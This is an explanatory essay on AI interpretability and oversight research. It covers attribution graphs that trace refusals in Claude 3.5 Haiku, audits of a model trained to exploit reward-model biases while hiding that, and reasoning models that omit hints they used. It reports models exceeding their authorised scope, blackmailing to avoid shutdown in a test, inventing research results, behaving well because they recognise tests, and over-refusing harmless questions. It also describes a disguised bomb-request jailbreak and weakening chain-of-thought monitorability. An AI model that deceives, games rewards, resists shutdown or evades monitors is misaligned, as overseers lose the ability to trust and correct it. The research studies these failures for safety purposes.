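Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

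Like the 2025 rollback of GPT-4o, this kept a faulty version from users without OpenAI having to know the cause, and users went without any improvements that version would have brought. Unlike the rolled-back version of GPT-4o, this one had never reached users.

The tests detected the problem before release, which they had failed to do with GPT-4o's sycophancy and with the long-running model. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on authorised scope, one of the areas where OpenAI had reported progress with GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. The progress may not have carried over to the next version, or OpenAI may have tested that version more strictly. In either case, OpenAI could withhold the model only because it misbehaved during testing. If the model had recognised the tests and kept within its limits until they ended, the results would have favoured releasing it.

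## Tracing a refusal inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Tests can show how often a model misbehaves, but not how it arrived at a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, is probably the most detailed attempt to explain how a model does this. It traces individual answers, including several refusals, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024. It explains parts of some refusals and describes in detail where the method failed.

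### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that lead from a prompt to one word of the answer. A diagram of the model's neurons would be unreadable, because a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons. For Haiku, its largest version had 30 million features. Training reduced the sum of two quantities:

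(neurons' output − features' output)² + penalty for active features

Because of the penalty, only around a hundred features are active at each word, and researchers can label many of them. Researchers build a "replacement model" by replacing the original model's neurons with these features. It keeps the original attention heads, which carry information between words.

The imitation is imperfect, and for a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next word as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had left out words that the original predicted very confidently, so the share would probably be higher for ordinary text. To study a prompt, they add back whatever the features failed to reproduce. The output then matches the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the added part, which appears in the graph as "error nodes". The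 researchers also hold fixed which earlier words each attention head draws on.

Each link in the graph shows how much one feature contributed to another:

strength of link = activity of the first feature × weight between the two features

A feature becomes active if the sum of its incoming links exceeds a threshold. The researchers work backwards from a word in the answer, delete the nodes that contribute little, and group features with similar meanings by hand. Deleting nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about a fifth of the explanation. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain.

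When Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", for example, the graph leads from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which lead to "Austin" together with features for capitals. The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

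### Refusing by default

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Haiku, which had no information about anyone of that name, apologised and said it could not find a record of him. When they gave it the same question as plain text to continue, rather than as a conversation, it wrote that he plays pickleball. Post-training had evidently taught the assistant not to guess.

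In the graph, the apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates these features directly, whatever the user asks, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. When the researchers asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replied "Basketball".

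The example below uses invented numbers to show how the links add up. The "can't answer" feature becomes active if the total is above zero.

| Person in the question | Conversation format | Unfamiliar name | Known answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | +2 | +1 | 0 | 3 |
| Michael Jordan | +2 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| Andrej Karpathy | +2 | 0 | −2.4 | −0.4 |

When asked for a paper by Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Haiku had recognised the name, which was enough to suppress the default refusal even without the answer. Once it had started to answer, it produced a plausible title. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, Haiku refused instead. In the table, halving Karpathy's −2.4 would raise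 his total to 0.8.

When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". This suggests that a model could evade a question by accident, saying it can't answer when it has learned the fact but its "known answer" features respond too weakly. If the pharmacy student's question about snake venom concerned an obscure snake, a model could refuse it for this reason and not because of any danger.

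The account is incomplete even for these questions. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their normal range to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### From specific harms to a refusal

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues studied such refusals by tracing Haiku's computation back from the word "I", since Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize".

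They then looked for connections that hold across many prompts. Features for specific harms, such as secret entrances to a computer system, are active mostly in ordinary text like that used in the first stage of training. These features feed more general "harmful request" features, which are typically active when a user asks an assistant for something harmful. These in turn feed features that produce a refusal. In graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly had a strong influence on the refusal. They fell loosely into groups with different meanings, so refusal in Haiku seems to involve more than one simple mechanism.

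The researchers suggest that the model learns about many kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general category of harmful requests. As evidence, they report that their method for finding features identified very few for refusal when it was trained only on ordinary text. This evidence is indirect, because ordinary text contains few refusals by an assistant, so the method might miss such features even if the model had them. But the suggestion would explain over-refusal well. If fine-tuning connected "poison" to "harmful request", a harmless question about venom could activate the same connection. This would also help explain why edits meant to reduce false refusals tend to weaken justified ones.

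Haiku does not always refuse a request just because it mentions a dangerous subject. When a user asked directly how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" together activated features for making a bomb. These activated features for requests about dangerous weapons, then the "harmful request" features, and finally the "I" of the refusal. In another prompt, the user disguised "bomb" as the initials of other words. Haiku spelled it out and began to comply before it refused. Features related to bombs were active as soon as the word appeared, but those for making a bomb were not. When the researchers strongly activated one of the features for making a bomb at that point, Haiku could refuse immediately. Strengthening features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to no more than 6%.

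### What the graphs leave out

The researchers say that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the researchers say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The figure is not an estimate for refusals in particular, since the prompts covered many subjects and the researchers did not choose them to represent what users ask.

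The work is also slow. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say an experienced researcher usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, although checking it can take longer. At two hours each, 1,000 refusals would take one person about a working year.

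Some refusals cannot be traced. In one test, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not tell what had activated the refusal features. The replacement model was probably trained on too little text of that kind to imitate Haiku on it.

The graph also leaves out part of how attention works. It shows what information an attention head carried from one word to another, but not why the head drew on that word. In the disguised bomb request, Haiku began to refuse only at the start of a new sentence, so the researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence. With attention held fixed, Haiku still mostly refused, but more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku went on complying. The most important step therefore ran through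 attention and was missing from the graph.

A graph also normally shows only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature being inactive, as the invented paper title did. The researchers found the inactive "can't answer" features by comparing questions about known and unknown people. A developer investigating an unexplained answer would first have to think of a suitable comparison.

Finally, the replacement model can produce the right output through a different mechanism from the original model's. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. The interventions in Haiku are therefore the more important evidence. Some of their results were guaranteed, because the technique forces certain direct effects in earlier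 layers to match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rightly give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The researchers usually traced answers with some idea of what they might find. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a harder test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to work out what was wrong with the model.

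The model's objective was to exploit the known biases of reward models. It learned about these biases from invented documents that described a study at Oxford. The researchers then trained it to act on some of the biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to act on other biases without being trained to. For example, after writing a poem, it often added a verse about having written a poem.

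Three of the four teams, which had the model's weights and training data, discovered the objective. Between them they used features, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. The exercise shows that outsiders can find a hidden objective if they have enough access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search documents that described the biases.

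Lindsey and colleagues later traced answers from the same model. One feature, which represented the biases described in the invented study, was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When the researchers suppressed this and related features, the probability of the extra verse about the poem fell from about 48% to 12%. They already knew the objective, so this tested the explanation, not whether the method could have discovered the objective.

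The chocolate habit had more than one cause. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed to this answer, but features for ordinary cooking contributed more. Training had apparently created a direct connection between recipes and chocolate, in addition to the general objective. Suppressing the bias features changed this answer to "vegetables", but a developer who removed only those features might still find chocolate in other recipes.

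Later work suggests that such artificial models can be too easy to investigate. *AuditBench* (2026) found that models with implanted behaviours often disclosed them when asked directly, so the researchers trained the models further not to. The paper also cites evidence that models trained on invented documents, as this one was, may be particularly easy to investigate by looking inside them.

### Words the model is ready to say

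*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a quicker way to look inside a model. Its Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns the activations at any point in the model into a ranked list of words, without a replacement model.

To build the lens, the researchers ran a model on 1,000 passages. For each layer they calculated how a small change in the activations would change the activations in the final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and took the average:

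*J* = average of (change in final activations / small change in activations at this layer)

They then apply *J* to the activations from a new text and pass the result through the model's usual last step, which gives every word a score. A high score for "spider" means activations like these, on average, make the model more likely to output "spider" at some point, even if its next word is a different one.

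For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". On 50 prompts that required a similar unspoken step, swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

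The researchers also applied the lens to an evasive answer. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research. The tester returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Claude didn't mention these results and instead reported research progress that it had made up. As Claude read the results, the lens listed words such as "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Claude had apparently taken the results for a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in a model's input to manipulate it.

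This is a plausible reason for the omission, and Claude's answer gave no hint of it. However, the researchers do not report removing these patterns to see whether Claude would then mention the results. The words show how Claude represented the results, but not whether this caused the omission or why Claude invented other news.

Another experiment used a fictional scenario in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for about 30 such words, explicit mentions of a test fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still declined in most runs, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour, but a developer who looked only at the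 model's actions could have missed it.

The patterns the lens detects, which the researchers call the J-space, never account for more than 10% of the variation in a model's activations. According to Anthropic, a model prevented from using its J-space still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost more complex abilities. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space. A stock refusal could be practised enough to do so, in which case the lens would miss its cause. But the researchers also found that post-training makes safety concerns appear in the J-space while the model is still reading a user's message, so the lens may well help explain some refusals.

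### Whether such methods can become reliable

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal of interpretability to a medical scan that could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He was willing to bet strongly that researchers would get there within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He based his optimism on the rapid progress in finding features and tracing how they interact, and on the auditing exercise.

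Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and commented on a draft of Lindsey's paper, is more sceptical. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that current interpretability methods are unlikely to be highly reliable, because they leave part of the model unexplained and researchers can't easily tell whether a problem is absent or they have missed it. He does not expect methods that study only a model's behaviour to be highly reliable either. He still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one of several imperfect safeguards.

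They disagree mainly about how much a search that finds nothing can prove. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and a method would detect such a problem a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a problem is

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8) ≈ 16%

so the developer has learned very little. If the method would detect the problem 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured a detection rate for real hidden problems. Lindsey and colleagues agree with the sceptics about their own method, writing that a failure to find problems would provide only "a very modest update" towards considering a model safe. They hope that better methods will change this.

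Gurnee and colleagues found concealed reasoning in commercial models and could sometimes test its effect, which supports Amodei's view that the tools are improving. Their results do not resolve Nanda's objection, because nobody knows how much similar reasoning the lens missed. At present his position seems better supported, at least when the goal is to prove that a model has no hidden problem. Explaining an answer that a developer has already seen is easier because the developer knows where to look, and even a partial explanation can be useful if an intervention supports it.

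### What operators can use

A company that uses Claude through Anthropic's API can't draw an attribution graph or apply the J-lens, because both require access to the model's activations. It can still compare prompts that differ in one respect, as the researchers did. For example, the questions about Batkin and Jordan differ only in the name, and the request for an advertisement for bleach and ammonia is only one ingredient away from an acceptable request.

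An operator could investigate the refused venom question in the same way, by sending it 20 times with a well-known snake and 20 times with an obscure one, then replacing "venom" with "plant extract". If the model refused mainly when the snake was obscure, it may not have recognised the subject. If it refused both venom questions but answered the one about the plant extract, the resemblance to questions about poison would be a more likely cause. A filter could produce the same pattern, so the operator would also have to check the format of the refusals. This comparison can show what triggers a refusal, and often a wording that avoids it, but not the mechanism that produces it.

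As in the Karpathy example, a model may answer only because it recognises a name. Operators whose products provide citations should therefore check them, even when they concern famous people, or give the model the documents it is supposed to cite.

Operators who run a model with published weights have more options. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the J-lens on an open model. Attribution graphs require more computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the features for a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The results would describe only that model. An operator could use them to guess why Claude refused a similar question, but would have to test the guess by sending prompts to Claude.

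## Asking the model for its reasons

An operator who wants to know why a model refused a request will often ask it. Suppose the pharmacy student asks why the assistant declined the question about snake venom, and it replies that the information could help someone poison another person. That explanation may be true, but anyone who had read only the conversation could have written it. The fact that it is plausible is therefore not evidence that the model had access to whatever caused the refusal.

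With a reasoning model, an operator may also be able to read the chain of thought. The model draws on it while answering, so it can affect the answer, unlike a later explanation. But some developers withhold it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly so that nobody would have a reason to train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

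### Two ways of adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a simple example of a false explanation when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The attribution graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

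Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. Training rewarded correct sums and explanations like those in the text, whether or not the explanations matched the model's calculations.

Haiku could give a false account of its reasons without intending to deceive. An explanation is another learned output, and the process that produces it may not have access to the process that produced the answer. Some access is possible, because attention can carry internal results from earlier in the conversation to the words the model is writing now. But the people and models that score explanations during training can't see how the answer was produced, so a plausible explanation will usually score as well as a true one.

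### Hints planted in questions

To check a chain of thought, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the options. If the model switched to that option, they concluded that it had used the hint, and checked whether the model acknowledged this in its reasoning. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and information obtained without permission.

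According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a follow-up study, the original study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39%. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* adds that the rates fell to 20% and 29% on potentially harmful prompts, and that both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so long reasoning is not a sign that the model has given a full account.

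At these rates, a missing acknowledgement is weak evidence that a hint had no influence. Suppose a hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the model acknowledges it in 10 of those 40. Someone who relied on the model's stated reasoning would conclude that the hint didn't affect the other 90 answers, and would be wrong about 30 of them.

Anthropic also tested whether further training would make the reasoning more complete. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the outcome helped modestly at first, but the gains levelled off. Another experiment rewarded models for exploiting hints. They learned to do so, but their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A reward can therefore strengthen a habit that doesn't appear in the chain of thought.

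A model can probably explain its response to a planted hint more easily than it can explain a learned refusal. The hint is in the prompt, where the model can read and quote it, while the cause of the refusal lies in the weights and in training examples that the model can no longer see.

### What counts as an acknowledgement

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. On average, the reasoning showed this in 69.7% of those runs. The rate for R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to R1.

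The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. Young also used a method that first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to other models. When the hint quoted a Stanford professor, this method judged that 97.3% of the answers acknowledged it, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 53.9% did. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but about half the time it apparently didn't make clear that the professor's opinion had decided the answer. A reader could easily mistake such reasoning for an independent argument for the same conclusion.

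The table compares Claude's judgements with a cruder count of whether the reasoning and the final answer contained words associated with the hint.

| Model | Reasoning judged to acknowledge the hint | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
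| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Across all 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. An operator who sees only the answers misses most of the acknowledgements, much as R1's answers about Chinese politics omitted subjects that its reasoning had mentioned. Young concludes that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the data do not establish this, because the prompt asked the models to choose an option and did not ask what had influenced them. A short answer may omit the hint for the same reason it omits most of the reasoning.

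Some of the unacknowledged changes may also have had nothing to do with the hint, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer. This matters most for the weakest hints. When Young told the models that they had chosen a particular option in an earlier conversation, they switched to it in 650 of 5,976 runs and acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of those. If the models had switched to that option by chance in 2% of all runs, the hint would not have caused about 120 of the 650 switches, and the acknowledgement rate for the rest would be about 44%. That is still low, but the difference is large enough to affect comparisons between hints.

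A model's size hardly predicted how often it acknowledged hints, so an operator can't assume that a larger model gives a fuller account of its reasons. Two models with 32 billion weights differed by almost 25 percentage points. Young thinks training methods matter more, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to tell which method helps.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) provides some contrary evidence, reporting that reasoning models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than other models do, across different kinds of cue and after allowing for false positives. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because a model can mention hints much more often than its predecessors and still omit most of those it uses.

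### Introspection and confession

Researchers can test whether a model has any access to its own internal state by changing that state without changing the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added a direction representing a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not have inferred it from the text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings.

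This is evidence that not everything a model says about itself is invented from the conversation. But the model missed the concept in about four trials out of five, and naming a concept that someone has strongly activated is easier than explaining a refusal that many components contributed to.

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to report its own misconduct. After its answer, the model writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a breach doesn't lower the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

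The 4.4% is a share of all cases, so it does not show how often the model confessed after breaking a rule. In 1,000 runs, it would mean 44 breaches that the model concealed or overlooked. The model would have confessed to 90% of its breaches if it had broken the rules in 440 of those runs, but to half if it had broken them in 88.

Confessions are a promising way to detect some kinds of evasion, such as presenting unfinished work as complete. They are less useful for explaining a refusal, because a model can correctly report that it declined a harmless question and still be unable to identify the cause. Confessions can also be false, as many of the smaller Qwen3 model's were.

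### An 86-turn conversation

Most users have neither special training methods nor access to a model's activations. Lee (2025) worked from a transcript instead in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The main evidence is a single 86-turn conversation that Lee had in Korean with an unnamed commercial model in December 2025. The paper examines 18 of the turns closely.

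The model readily analysed other companies. For example, it concluded that a hiring start-up offering to replace the whole hiring process had almost no chance of succeeding in South Korea. But when Lee asked for critical judgements about its own provider, it said it couldn't make them without internal documents. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, the psychological finding that people and animals may stop trying after repeated experiences they can't control.

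The transcript shows that the model could analyse companies without internal documents, so a general inability to do this does not explain its refusals. But assessing a start-up's prospects is different from judging whether a provider manipulates its users, so the comparison is limited. A better test would be to ask the same question about several companies, including the provider, in separate conversations, and to repeat it many times.

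The transcript provides very little evidence about what caused the refusals, and Lee explicitly makes no causal claim. Filters, a system prompt or training could each have produced the refusals. Lee considers simple keyword filtering unlikely because the model also refused rephrased questions, but a trained classifier could recognise those too. The word "learned" in the paper's term is therefore an untested interpretation.

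The model's own account does not settle the matter either. When Lee pointed out the inconsistency, the model agreed that it was obvious and attributed it to constraints that certain keywords activated. But Lee had deliberately pressured the model by pointing out contradictions and demanding explanations, and assistants tend to agree with users. He later presented the model's behaviour as that of a fictional system and asked what purpose would fit it. The model's reply included "a tool for gaslighting all of humanity". Lee treats this as informative about the model's role, though not as proof of anyone's intentions. But the model could just as well have been continuing the suspicious story that the conversation had already built up.

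An operator can check for this kind of agreement by starting two new conversations about the same refusal and suggesting a different cause in each. If the model accepts both, its agreement is not evidence for either cause.

Refusals also became more common as the conversation went on, which Lee interprets as the effect of accumulated pressure. But he asked more questions about the provider later in the conversation, which could explain the increase without any such effect. He describes the tendency to refuse with the formula

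tendency to refuse = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*A* − *C*)))

where *A* is the pressure to comply with policy, *C* is the model's competence, and β determines how sharply the tendency responds to the difference. Nobody measured *A* or *C*. Lee estimated the difference between them for each of the 86 turns from his own labels for those turns, so the resulting curve cannot serve as independent evidence for the labels.

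One of Lee's conclusions is partly circular. He chose a smoothing setting that gave an average probability of about 0.5 to the turns in which the model talked about itself, then interpreted the values near 0.5 as a sign that such talk arises in an uncertain state between answering and refusing. He acknowledges that his choice of setting was a matter of interpretation, and that generalising would require studying other users and models.

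### Why written reasoning became useful for monitoring

A chain of thought can leave out some causes of a model's answer and still help a developer catch misbehaviour, as long as it contains enough signs of that misbehaviour. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well someone can detect a property of a model's behaviour, such as sabotage, by reading its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) states that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. The accompanying paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Monitoring Monitorability*, agrees that the method has worked well, but warns that changes in training or data, or larger models, could make it less reliable.

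*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning worked. Language models' architecture limits how much they can compute before producing each word, so they have to write down intermediate steps on difficult tasks. Models also have difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

The first reason suggests that written reasoning will be more informative about some kinds of evasion than others. A model that plans a complicated deception may need to write out part of the plan. But a model can refuse the venom question without planning, and R1 often gave its stock political answers without writing out any reasoning.

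### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Nine months after its favourable assessment, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. The decrease appeared across most output lengths. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought.

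OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI therefore thinks the risk of Astra evading monitors may largely be limited to tasks that require little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring about elaborate sabotage, but less so about simple evasive habits, which may need hardly any reasoning.

The decline also affects other measurements that depend on the chain of thought. For example, OpenAI counts how often Astra reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. In a revision to the system card, OpenAI emphasised that this measure covers only what the model writes down, so a fall in the count would be as hard to interpret as the drop in Sol's mentions of being tested.

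Pachocki gives three explanations for the decline:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to keep training from influencing the reasoning.
- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better initial training has made models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

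The last two explanations weaken Korbak's reasons for expecting useful chains of thought. A model that can do more without writing depends less on writing down its steps, and one that controls its reasoning better can more easily leave something out. Pachocki's essay gives no measurements of how much each factor contributes.

The mixing of reasoning with other messages may be the easiest of the three to address, since developers choose what they supervise. Models' growing ability to reason without writing it down is harder to avoid, because it comes from the same progress that makes them more useful. Pachocki hopes that understanding better how training objectives interact could restore some monitorability. He also wants to combine written reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a model's activations, and gives confessions as an example. He still expects AI progress to be increasingly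 limited by how much confidence developers have in their monitoring.
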